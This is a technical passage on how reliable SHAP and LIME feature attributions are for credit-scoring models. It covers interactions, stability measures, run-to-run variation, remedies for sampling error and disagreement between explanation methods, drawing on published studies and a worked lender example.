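People find even short lists of interactions difficult. In *FINCH* (2025), people with a lot of experience in machine learning tried a tool for displaying interactions. All of them struggled with the display of the interaction effect, and only three eventually felt they understood it. In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, only a few participants could correctly read a coloured chart of two interacting features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) cites research in which longer explanations took more time and effort to understand and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusion.

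One compromise is to report only the interactions that matter. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) sorts the features into groups, with significantly interacting features in the same group, and gives each group one number. This works well if a model has a few separate pairs of interacting features. In the lender's model, the debt ratio interacts with both other features, so all three would end up in one group with a contribution of 0.25. Both applicants would then get the same uninformative explanation.

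For this model, a good explanation is "Because your debt ratio is above 40 percent, your short time in the job decided the outcome." This is accurate, and an applicant could understand it without knowing what an interaction is. But writing it requires knowing the model's structure, which a list of SHAP values doesn't show.

A lender can check whether its model has enough interaction to make SHAP attributions unreliable. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, suggest training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model matches the complex model's accuracy, or can closely imitate its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. Imitation is the better test, because the complex model may contain interactions even if an additive model is equally accurate without them.

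The test has to cover applicants in general. In the constructed example, the closest additive model is $0.1 + 0.25A + 0.25C$. It gives both refused applicants the right score but explains only half of the variance in scores across the background data. For everyone who has short tenure or many inquiries but not both, it predicts 0.35, when their actual score is either 0.1 or 0.6.

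## How far an attribution moves when the case changes slightly

In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) tested whether LIME and SHAP give similar cases similar attributions. They wanted this because an explanation of how a model behaves around a case should stay roughly the same for nearby cases, and because anyone who uses the explanation to predict the effect of a small change, such as a slightly higher income, needs it to remain valid after the change.

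Their measure divides the change in the attribution by the change in the case, and looks for the nearby case that makes this ratio largest:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions for case $x$, the double bars denote distance, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the neighbourhood, which they set to 0.1. A function is Lipschitz continuous if some fixed number caps this ratio, so $\hat L$ is usually called the local Lipschitz estimate. A high $\hat L$ means low stability.

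For the lender's linear model, SHAP has a ratio of 1. One more percentage point of debt changes the attribution for debt by one point, while an extra thousand of income changes the attribution for income by only half a point. This ratio depends on the units, though. If the lender recorded the debt ratio as 0.45 instead of 45, SHAP's ratio would be 100. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote that no single value is ideal, and used the measure only to compare methods.

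In a model with a cutoff, the ratio of the change in attribution to the change in input has no upper limit. If the model subtracts 20 points above a debt ratio of 40 percent, the SHAP values at 39.9 and 40.1 percent differ by 20 over a distance of 0.2, a ratio of 100. At 39.99 and 40.01 percent, the ratio is 1,000. A very high value may therefore mean only that the search tested points close to a cutoff.

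### The 2018 results

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested LIME and SHAP on artificial data with two features. Both methods gave stable attributions for a linear classifier. For a small neural network, the attributions varied considerably between some neighbouring points, and those from LIME often contradicted those from SHAP.

For real data, they used the UCI repository, a public collection of test datasets. They trained a random forest on each dataset, drew 200 test cases and searched around each one for the neighbour with the largest ratio. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, they tried only 40 neighbours per case and may well have missed the worst one. They still found an almost identical neighbour with a considerably different explanation in a dataset of Boston house prices. For COMPAS, a set of records about US defendants, they compared real cases with each other, because the features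 are categories and can't change by small amounts. They used about 600 test cases and a logistic regression for this comparison.

They also tested methods for explaining image classifiers. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the predicted probability of its breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation changed markedly. They concluded that most current methods were not robust, and that methods like LIME and SHAP, which feed altered inputs to the model, were more likely to be unstable than methods that use the model's gradients.

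The examples are convincing, but the tabular experiment is harder to interpret. The paper plots the ratios without giving their values or a threshold for failure. Because a random forest is made entirely of cutoffs, even a perfectly accurate attribution would have very high ratios near them. LIME's ratios also include sampling noise, because two runs on the same case can differ, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance inflates it.

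### Later tests on tabular data

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) left LIME and SHAP out of their tests in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* because they took the instability of both methods as settled, citing the 2018 experiment among others. They tested three methods designed for neural networks on eight tabular datasets. They made the altered copies more realistic by moving each case slightly towards a typical case from a neighbouring cluster instead of adding random noise, and they compared the order of the features instead of the size of the attributions. A case's score is the average rank correlation between its own explanation and those of about 100 copies that the network puts in the same class as the original, so a score of 1 means that the order never changes.

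They combined the three methods into one ranking and called a case non-robust if it scored below 0.80. In HELOC, a dataset of applications for home-equity credit, 28 percent of test cases were non-robust. Another 9.2 percent scored above 0.80, but similar cases tended to score below it. The results depended on how they combined the methods. In a dataset on bank marketing, 27.7 percent of cases were non-robust under their own procedure and 39 percent when they simply averaged the attributions. In a dataset of mushrooms, almost every case was non-robust, although the network classified every mushroom correctly. They blamed this on using one threshold for all datasets, which suggests that the percentages are only a rough guide.

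The same team later extended the test to other kinds of model. In *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025), they explained a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, each with its own attribution method. The explanations of the nearest-neighbour classifier were the least robust on average.

Two studies that compared LIME and SHAP found SHAP more stable. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored stability for business decisions such as lending, and LIME scored lower overall. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) used simple models whose correct attributions can be worked out. SHAP was the most stable method on the 2018 measure, while LIME seemed the least stable but was also the most accurate.

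Rankings of attribution methods by stability may depend on how stability is measured. The size of a change in attributions depends on their scale, which differs between LIME and SHAP. LIME also has an advantage when the changes to the case are small, because it groups feature values into bins and a small change seldom moves a value into another bin. This kind of stability is weak evidence that the attributions are accurate.

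The model and the data matter at least as much as the method. On the German Credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* gives LIME a stability score of 0.791 when it explains a random forest and 0.636 when it explains LightGBM, another model built from decision trees. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and a third method on 32 datasets, using 20 slightly altered copies of each case. They concluded that the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features seemed to influence the quality of explanations most. A lender therefore can't rely on a published ranking of methods and would have to test its own model.

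### Whether instability is a fault

Critics of LIME and SHAP see these results as a reason not to trust the explanations. If a trivial change in an applicant's income changes the main reason for a refusal, the reason seems arbitrary, and comparing it with the reason given to someone else is pointless.

Others reply that the model's behaviour may change sharply between similar cases, as it did for the applicants with debt ratios of 41 and 39 percent, and that an explanation that changed smoothly would then be false. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes two similar cases whose explanations differ because the classifier's boundary bends between them, so the measured instability comes from the model, not the explainer.

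Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had raised this problem themselves, and thought the answer depended on the purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to know everything that affected the output, including the model's quirks. Someone who wants to understand what is being modelled, such as why people default, needs explanations that ignore the quirks, and these may have to be more stable than the model. Hancox-Li (2020), then at the US lender Capital One, makes a similar distinction in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, arguing that robustness is desirable to the extent that people want explanations to reflect real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li adds that explanations that aren't robust can be a moral hazard in some contexts.

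A refused applicant's needs seem closer to those of the person debugging. An explanation that left out the model's quirks would not describe the decision the model made about her. But if she uses the explanation as general advice on becoming a safer borrower, she is relying on it to reflect a pattern in the world, and a reason that holds only within a percentage point of her current debts is poor advice.

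### Separating the method from the model

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved that if a model is likely to be smooth around a case, SHAP and several other methods are likely to be stable there. For SHAP, suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two cases. Each coalition value is an average of outputs, so it obeys the same limit. A marginal contribution is the difference between two coalition values, so it can change by at most $2L$ times the distance. The Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so it too can change by at most $2L$ times the distance.

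The other result concerns explanations that are less stable than the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) evaluates an attribution by how well it predicts the change in output when the inputs change. If the model responds to such changes in nearly the same way at two neighbouring points, accurate attributions for those points must give nearly the same predictions. So if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, it must be inaccurate somewhere nearby. Instability in an explanation is therefore a fault only when it exceeds the model's own.

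To apply this in practice, researchers need a measure that takes the model's behaviour into account. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that the 2018 ratio assumes the model behaves alike on similar inputs. They proposed relative stability, which has the general form

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\bigl\lVert(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(\Delta(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\bigr)},$$

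where $x'$ is a nearby case with the same predicted class and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The numerator is the percentage change in each attribution, so that methods with different scales are comparable. There are three versions of $\Delta$: the relative change in the input, the relative change in the model's internal representation (the numbers that a hidden layer of a neural network computes), and the change in the model's raw output. If the explanation changes a lot but the internal representation does too, the second version gives a moderate score.

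One study tested six attribution methods and a random control on three datasets, including German Credit, using 100 cases per dataset and 50 altered copies of each case. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over many noisy copies of the case, was the most stable, by an average margin of 12.7 percent on the study's new measures. One weakness of these measures is that their formula divides by the original attribution, so a feature with an attribution near zero can dominate the score.

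Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, redefined similar inputs as those that are close together and also give close raw model outputs for the predicted class. They trained a generative network to produce inputs similar to a given image, then averaged the change in the attributions. To check that this measured the method and not the model, they used a well-trained and a badly trained classifier on each of three image datasets. Their measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both classifiers, while an older measure changed the order. On a dataset of small photographs, the older measure placed Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the badly trained one.

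This is decent evidence that the new measure depends less on how well the model was trained. However, the researchers deliberately allowed large differences in output, so the new condition may have added little in these experiments to the usual requirement that both inputs fall in the same class. They also tested no tabular data. SmoothGrad, the second most stable method, was the least faithful, which they took as a hint that stability and faithfulness may conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) argues that the two need not conflict.

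Comparing outputs doesn't solve the problem of the two refused applicants either. Both had a predicted risk of 0.6, so a measure based on outputs would treat them as the same case and count the difference in their attributions entirely as instability. Only a measure based on the model's internal representation could detect that the model had switched from one feature to another. Agarwal and colleagues' second version might do this for a neural network, but a model made of decision trees has no hidden layers, so someone would first have to decide what its internal representation is.

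### Whether the same explanation means the same prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, start from the explanation instead of the case. If two people receive the same explanation, the model should have made the same prediction for both. They call this consistency, yet another use of the word, and define it for a case $x$ as

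$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\ \big|\ e(x')=e(x)\bigr),$$

where $f$ is the predicted class, $e$ is the explanation, and $x'$ is drawn at random from the cases the model will meet in use. The average over all cases shows how well someone could guess the decision from the explanation alone.

SHAP is perfectly consistent in the sense that two people with identical SHAP values must have identical scores, because the values add up to the gap between the score and the average prediction. LIME's coefficients have no such constraint. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with a model that outputs 1 if two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) belong to different classes, but LIME gives both the same explanation, with a coefficient of 0 for the first feature and 0.44 for the second. This happens because LIME explains whichever class the model predicted,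 and the second feature supports the prediction in both cases. A positive second feature makes class 1 more likely around the first point and class 0 more likely around the other.

LIME's bins cause a similar failure. Suppose 39.9 and 40.1 percent fall into the same bin, and the 20-point penalty above 40 percent decides whether the lender approves the loan. Two otherwise identical applicants on either side of the cutoff would receive the same LIME attributions, apart from sampling noise, but opposite decisions. LIME would do very well on the 2018 measure and fail this one, while SHAP would do the reverse. For someone who wants to know why the lender refused her, SHAP's result is clearly better.

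The guarantee for SHAP covers only the exact attribution values, but people usually receive a simplified version. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency for boosted-tree models, using several ways of simplifying the attributions.

| Dataset | SHAP, exact | SHAP, one decimal | LIME, one decimal | SHAP, signs of top five | LIME, signs of top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
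| Adult (personal income) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Forest cover | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Exact SHAP values score near zero because almost every exact list of values occurs only once in the data, and the estimate counts a list without a match as zero, so these scores don't contradict the proof. The same problem lowers some of the other scores, especially for heart disease, which had only 303 patients. With values given to one decimal, SHAP does better than LIME on all four of these datasets, though it does worse on two others with many classes. If a lender reported only the five strongest features and their directions, SHAP's advantage on the bank data would almost disappear.

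### Comparing a case with its neighbours

Standard SHAP compares each case with the whole background set, however different those people are. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, proposed Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to background cases that resemble the case. When it fills in the features outside a coalition $S$, background case $x^{(i)}$ has the weight

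$$w_i=\exp\!\Bigl(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S},\,x^{(i)}_{\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP values. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the attributions shrink to zero, because the case is compared only with near-copies of itself.

An attribution can correctly be positive when a case is compared with all the data and negative when it is compared only with similar cases. In a model of daily bicycle rentals, SHAP gave temperature a positive attribution for a hot day, since people generally rent more bicycles in warm weather. The correlation between temperature and rentals over all days was +0.47. Neighbourhood SHAP with a small $\sigma$ gave temperature a negative attribution for the same day. Among days with similar temperatures the correlation was −0.08, so on very hot days extra heat seems to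 put people off slightly.

A comparison with similar people may not be what a refused applicant needs. The applicant who earns 32,000 and spends 45 percent of it on debt scores 31 under the linear model. If similar people earn 33,000 and spend 43 percent on average, and the two features are independent, Neighbourhood SHAP would give her −0.5 for income and −2 for debt. These add up to the 2.5 points between her score and her neighbours' average. But that average is only 33.5, and the lender refuses anyone below 40. She would learn why she scored slightly lower than other people who were mostly refused too, but very little about why the lender refused her.

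The method also does not remove jumps. With the 20-point penalty and neighbours spread evenly around the cutoff, an applicant at 39.9 percent would get about +10 for debt and one at 40.1 percent about −10. The method does change the attributions for people far from the cutoff, who would get roughly zero because their neighbours are all on the same side. Users also have to choose $D$ and $\sigma$, and the results vary more where there are few similar cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which needs no extra runs of the model.

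They also describe Smoothed SHAP, which averages the ordinary SHAP values of similar people. Comparing a person's own values with this average can show that the case is unusual. For a 42-year-old in the Adult data, age had a positive SHAP value and education a negative one, while for similar people the signs were reversed. Averaging also makes the values more stable, and they suggest this could be useful when inputs are uncertain, such as a person's weight, which varies during the day.

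The average may not match the attribution for any actual applicant. If 30 percent of the background cases have debt ratios above 40 percent, the penalty gives applicants below that cutoff a SHAP value of +6 and applicants above it −14. Smoothing over equal numbers of each gives −4. That might be a fair answer when the lender knows an applicant's debt ratio only to the nearest few percent, but it is wrong when the ratio is known exactly.

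## One refused loan explained twice by the same method

The tests on similar applicants always changed at least one feature. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the applicant, the model and the prediction fixed and ran SHAP again. The model gave one applicant in the German Credit data a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked her savings, employment history and loan duration as the top three features, while another ranked three different features highest, namely her checking account, existing credits and credit history.

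They also report a set of five runs for this applicant. These are the features that reached the top three in at least one of them:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
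| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

Employment history never ranked in the top three in these five runs, so the run that listed it presumably belongs to a different set. No feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German Credit applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of five runs.

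### Where the randomness enters

Shapley values are deterministic once the model, the case and the background data are fixed. The randomness comes from two shortcuts that make the computation feasible.

The same method can explain a decision differently from one run to the next if it uses a random sample of past applicants as background data. Suppose the incomes of the applicants in the lender's linear model have a standard deviation of 20,000. The average of 100 randomly drawn incomes will then typically miss the true average by 20,000/√100 = 2,000. The model gives half a point per thousand of income, so this error moves the attribution for income by a point. If debt ratios have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the attribution for debt moves by about 1.2 points. The refused applicant with −4 for income and −15 for debt would get the same main reason every time. But for someone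 with −4 and −4.5, the order would flip in more than a third of runs.

The other shortcut is to sample coalitions. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, describe how Kernel SHAP does this with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. It includes all 30 coalitions with only one feature present or only one missing, and all 210 with only two present or only two missing. It then draws the remaining 960 at random from more than 32,000 others, so a second run draws a different 960.

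### The experiment

Hwang and colleagues trained five types of model on each of four datasets: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost (another model built from trees), a simple neural network, and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data. They ran Kernel SHAP five times for each person in the test set, with 100 background rows per run, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Separate random seeds for training and for explaining let them rerun the explanation on one trained model. (They also retrained the models, which changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on the two small datasets and less on the two large ones.)

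To compare two runs, they used the Jaccard distance between the sets of top three features, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If the explanation from one run contains savings, duration and amount, and the explanation from another contains savings, duration and credit history, they share two of the four features, so the distance is 0.5. With one shared feature it is 0.8, and with none it is 1.

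They then measured how often the distance exceeded a randomised reference level. To set this level, they slightly shuffled a ranking of the features, so that each additional pair of features in the wrong order made a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. They calculated the average distance between two such rankings for a range of plausible factors and used the lowest average, which was 0.298 for German Credit.

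Two different top-three sets are always at least 0.5 apart, which is already above the reference. So the reference doesn't affect the top-three results, which are the shares of run pairs in which at least one of the three features changed. It also can't show that SHAP varies more than expected by chance, because Hwang and colleagues chose the amount of shuffling to match the variation they observed. They call their reference levels pragmatic yardsticks.

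These are the results for the FT-Transformer with randomly sampled background data:

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Features | People explained | Run pairs with different top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Bad credit risk | 16 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 8 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious late payment within two years | 10 | 9,000 | 49% |

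The FT-Transformer had the most disagreement of the five model types, so these figures are close to a worst case for data of this size. Longer lists of reasons changed more often. On German Credit, the top two features differed in 14 percent of comparisons and the top five in 46 percent, averaged over four ways of choosing the background data.

A change in the third reason matters less than a change in the main one. The feature given as the main reason differed in only 4.4 percent of run pairs on German Credit and 5.9 percent on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit it differed in 42.9 percent, and for two thirds of the people at least two of the five runs gave different main reasons. However, only about 7 percent of the people in that dataset fell seriously behind on payments, so most of these unstable explanations presumably concern people a lender would accept.

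On the three datasets with ten features or fewer, Kernel SHAP covered every coalition, so the disagreement must come from sampling the background data. On German Credit, it covered only 1,024 of 65,536 coalitions. When Hwang and colleagues used the whole training set as background, the disagreement on Diabetes fell to zero. On German Credit, the two neural networks' top three features still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of comparisons, probably because of coalition sampling.

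Coalition sampling is a bigger problem when there are many features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, 1,024 coalitions are a negligible fraction of the total, and the top three features differed in about 80 percent of comparisons.

### Why distance measures missed the problem

Many studies of explanations measure the Euclidean distance between two lists of attributions (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). By this measure, almost no pair of runs exceeded its reference level. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability. Small changes can still reorder attributions that are close together. The applicant's median attributions for loan amount and credit history, for example, differ by only 0.004.

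Part of the contrast comes from the reference levels, though. The reference for rankings compares two lightly shuffled versions of the same order. The reference for distances sets a much lower standard of agreement, because it compares two lists that each divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random. The formula for this reference gives at least 0.13 for German Credit. Two of the applicant's runs could be as much as 0.138 apart on the six features in the table only if they fell at opposite ends of all six ranges. Her explanations would probably pass the distance test, but it is so lenient that almost any explanations would.

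Explanations of confident predictions also varied. They generally varied less for people with a predicted probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 than for those between 0.4 and 0.6, but several model types showed the reverse on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. This is possibly because the attributions for confident predictions are small. If the average predicted risk is 7 percent and a person's is 2 percent, the attributions of ten features add up to a difference of only five percentage points, and a small sampling error can change their order.

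### The same problem in LIME

Researchers noticed the problem earlier in LIME, which draws new artificial copies of the case on every run. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, using 56,311 loan records from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a boosted-tree model to predict bad payers and ran LIME ten times on a borrower whom the model correctly expected to repay. When the neighbourhood width and penalty were well chosen, the runs agreed that his credit bureau score and lack of missed instalments mattered most, but when they were poorly chosen, each run gave a different explanation.

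They proposed two indices, each from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average percentage of selected features that two runs share. If two runs each select seven features and share five, that pair scores 71. The Coefficients Stability Index puts a 95 percent confidence interval around each coefficient and measures how often the intervals from two runs overlap. Computing both took about ten seconds on a laptop, so a lender could check individual cases.

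The coefficients index is the weaker of the two indices, because a high score doesn't show that two runs gave similar numbers. Noisier coefficients have wider intervals, so if the intervals are accurate, those from two runs will overlap more than 99 percent of the time however noisy the coefficients are.

A wider neighbourhood usually makes LIME more repeatable, because more of the copies get substantial weight, but it also makes the explanation less local. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats this as a trade-off and looks for the most stable explanation that is still locally relevant.

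### Larger and better samples

One remedy is to sample more coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that Kernel SHAP's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of coalitions sampled, so halving the error takes four times as many coalitions. They also derived a formula for the standard error, which in an example with four features matched the actual spread over 1,000 repetitions even at the smallest sample they tried, 256.

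Using more background data also makes SHAP values more consistent. In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022), which used hospital records, the variance of the SHAP values for age fell from 153 with 100 background rows to 22 with 500 and 11 with 1,000. In Hwang and colleagues' worst case, the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, 49 percent of pairs of runs disagreed on the top three features with 100 rows, and 19 percent still did with 1,600.

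Averaging several runs works much like using more background data in a single run. Each coalition value is an average over the background data, so if every run covers all the coalitions, the average of five runs, each with a different 100 rows, equals the result of one run with all 500. The spread between separate runs also gives an idea of the remaining error.

Choosing the sample more carefully can give more accurate SHAP values with the same amount of computation. One technique is to pair each sampled order of revealing the features with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single pair gives the exact Shapley values if the model has no interactions among three or more features. The model with job tenure, credit inquiries and debt ratio meets this condition. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 41 percent, revealing tenure, then inquiries, then debt ratio gives them attributions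 of 0.125, 0.125 and 0, respectively. The reverse order gives tenure 0.25 and the other two features 0. The averages for tenure, inquiries and debt ratio are 0.1875, 0.0625 and 0, which are exactly her SHAP values. Two orders drawn independently could easily have given tenure and inquiries equal attributions.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, choose background rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. They report that this is often as accurate as random sampling while using a third to half as many rows. Hwang and colleagues found a modest benefit in their tests. The share of run pairs with different leading features fell from 42.9 to 32.0 percent on Give Me Some Credit but rose from 4.4 to 4.9 percent on German Credit.

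### Exact computation for trees

For models made of decision trees, Tree SHAP doesn't sample coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains the calculation for one tree and one background case at a time. If the applicant and the background case go the same way at a split, it doesn't matter whose value the algorithm uses. The splits where they go different ways determine which mixtures of the two reach each leaf, and a formula then gives the Shapley values without listing the coalitions.

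*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) compares the software's two variants. The interventional variant uses background data, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. The path-dependent variant doesn't need background data because it uses information stored in the trees. Its values can therefore depend on how the trees are built as well as on what the model predicts.

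Both variants return the same answer every time if the background data is fixed, but the interventional values change if a lender draws a new background sample for each run. Hwang and colleagues used Kernel SHAP even for their tree models. On the three datasets where Kernel SHAP covered every coalition, computing exact tree values with the same random backgrounds would presumably have produced the same disagreement. A lender with a tree model should therefore also fix the background data, preferably using the whole training set.

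### Agreement without accuracy

A lender can make repeated runs agree perfectly just by fixing the random seed, but this doesn't make the explanation more accurate. The software makes the same sampling error every time, so the applicant never sees a second explanation that contradicts the first.

More sophisticated remedies can have the same weakness. Kelodjou and colleagues made Kernel SHAP fully repeatable by choosing a budget that covers complete groups of coalitions, such as all those with one feature present or one missing. Using only that smallest group is also very fast. The results were close to the exact SHAP values on a dataset of house prices, but much further from them for a random forest that predicted credit-card defaults. For the random forest, the average $R^2$ was 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match, although the rankings agreed better, with a correlation of 0.64. That comparison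 used only ten cases.

Another shortcut is to use clustered background data. K-Means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides the training data into groups and represents each by its centre. Hwang and colleagues found that runs with these centres agreed very closely with each other but often differed from explanations that used the full training set. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89 percent of comparisons with K-Means, against 6 percent with random sampling. K-Means also did badly for the other model types, but some of the neural-network comparisons are less reliable because the model's output differed between the runs.

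A cluster's centre can mislead because a model's prediction for an average person may differ from its average prediction. Suppose the 20-point penalty above a debt ratio of 40 percent applies to a cluster with equal numbers of people at 35 and 45 percent. They lose 10 points on average, but a person at the centre, 40 percent, would lose none. For an applicant at 45 percent, the attribution for debt would be −10 with the real people as background and −20 with the centre. Hwang and colleagues point out that −20 isn't strictly an error, since different background data defines a different question. But the lender probably didn't mean to answer that question.

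### Reporting the uncertainty

Another approach is to show how uncertain the attributions are. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which give each attribution a credible interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. They computed 95 percent intervals from 100 samples and checked whether these contained the attributions computed from 10,000 samples. On the German Credit dataset, BayesLIME's intervals did so 96.9 percent of the time and BayesSHAP's 89.6 percent, so BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow.

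The method can also estimate how many more samples an explanation needs to reach a chosen precision. For images of a handwritten digit, this number ranged from 200 to 20,000, so any single default will be too high for some cases and too low for others. But the intervals describe the sampling of copies or coalitions and don't seem to cover the choice of background data, which caused most of the problems in Hwang and colleagues' experiment.

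Two recent methods deal with uncertainty in the model itself. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines how far the attributions could move if each tree had seen a few more cases with unknown outcomes. RoSHAP (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) refits the model on many resampled versions of the data and ranks features higher if their attributions are often nonzero, large and steady. In a simulation with ten real predictors among 1,000 features, it placed eight of them in its top 12, while a single SHAP run placed four. But RoSHAP adds up attributions over everyone in the data, so it can't explain an individual refusal.

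Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the median, the range and how often each feature reached the top three. They use the term "stable core" for the features that reach the top three in at least four runs out of five. This would be a useful check for most people, but the German Credit applicant's stable core is empty, so a lender following this advice would have to give her six possible reasons without identifying a main one.

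In her case, removing the sampling error would be better than reporting it. Using all 790 training rows and all 65,536 coalitions would take about 52 million model evaluations, compared with about 100,000 for one of the original runs. That is a lot of computation for a single explanation, but feasible for a disputed one. It would give her one definite ranking for that background data, although if two features' attributions differed by 0.004, the lender would still have little reason to tell her that one mattered more.

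## One prediction explained by six methods

SHAP returns the same attribution every time if the background data is fixed and it evaluates every coalition of features, but LIME or another method may still give a different one. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022, revised 2024), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how much such methods disagree and asked what people do about it.

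The researchers began by interviewing 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, all of whom used methods like LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 (84 percent) had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Almost all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

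### Measuring agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal, and these are the four largest attributions from each, ignoring sign:

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt ratio, −15 | Debt ratio, −20 |
| 2 | Income, −4 | Credit inquiries, −6 |
| 3 | Credit inquiries, −3 | Income, +5 |
| 4 | Job tenure, −2 | Savings, −4 |

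- Feature agreement is the share of the top features that appear on both lists. Here it is 3/4.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign. Income drops out, which leaves 2/4.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position. Only the debt ratio qualifies, so it is 1/4.

They also used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the features and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

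Scores on these measures need to be compared with what chance would produce. COMPAS has seven features, and Krishna and colleagues usually compared the top five. Two random rankings of seven features always share at least 60 percent of their top five, and 71 percent on average, but they put the same feature in the same position only 14 percent of the time. A score of 0.7 on this dataset would therefore be about what chance produces for feature agreement, but far above chance for rank agreement.

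### The results

The comparison covered six methods. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the model's outputs. The other four use its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes:

- Gradient reports this rate as it is.
- SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the case.
- Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds it up along a straight path from a reference case, often all zeros, to the actual case.

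Krishna and colleagues applied these methods to COMPAS, German Credit, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling error probably explains little of the disagreement.

For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, partly because it has 20 features, and two random rankings of 20 features match in only 5 percent of positions on average. Disagreement was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model.

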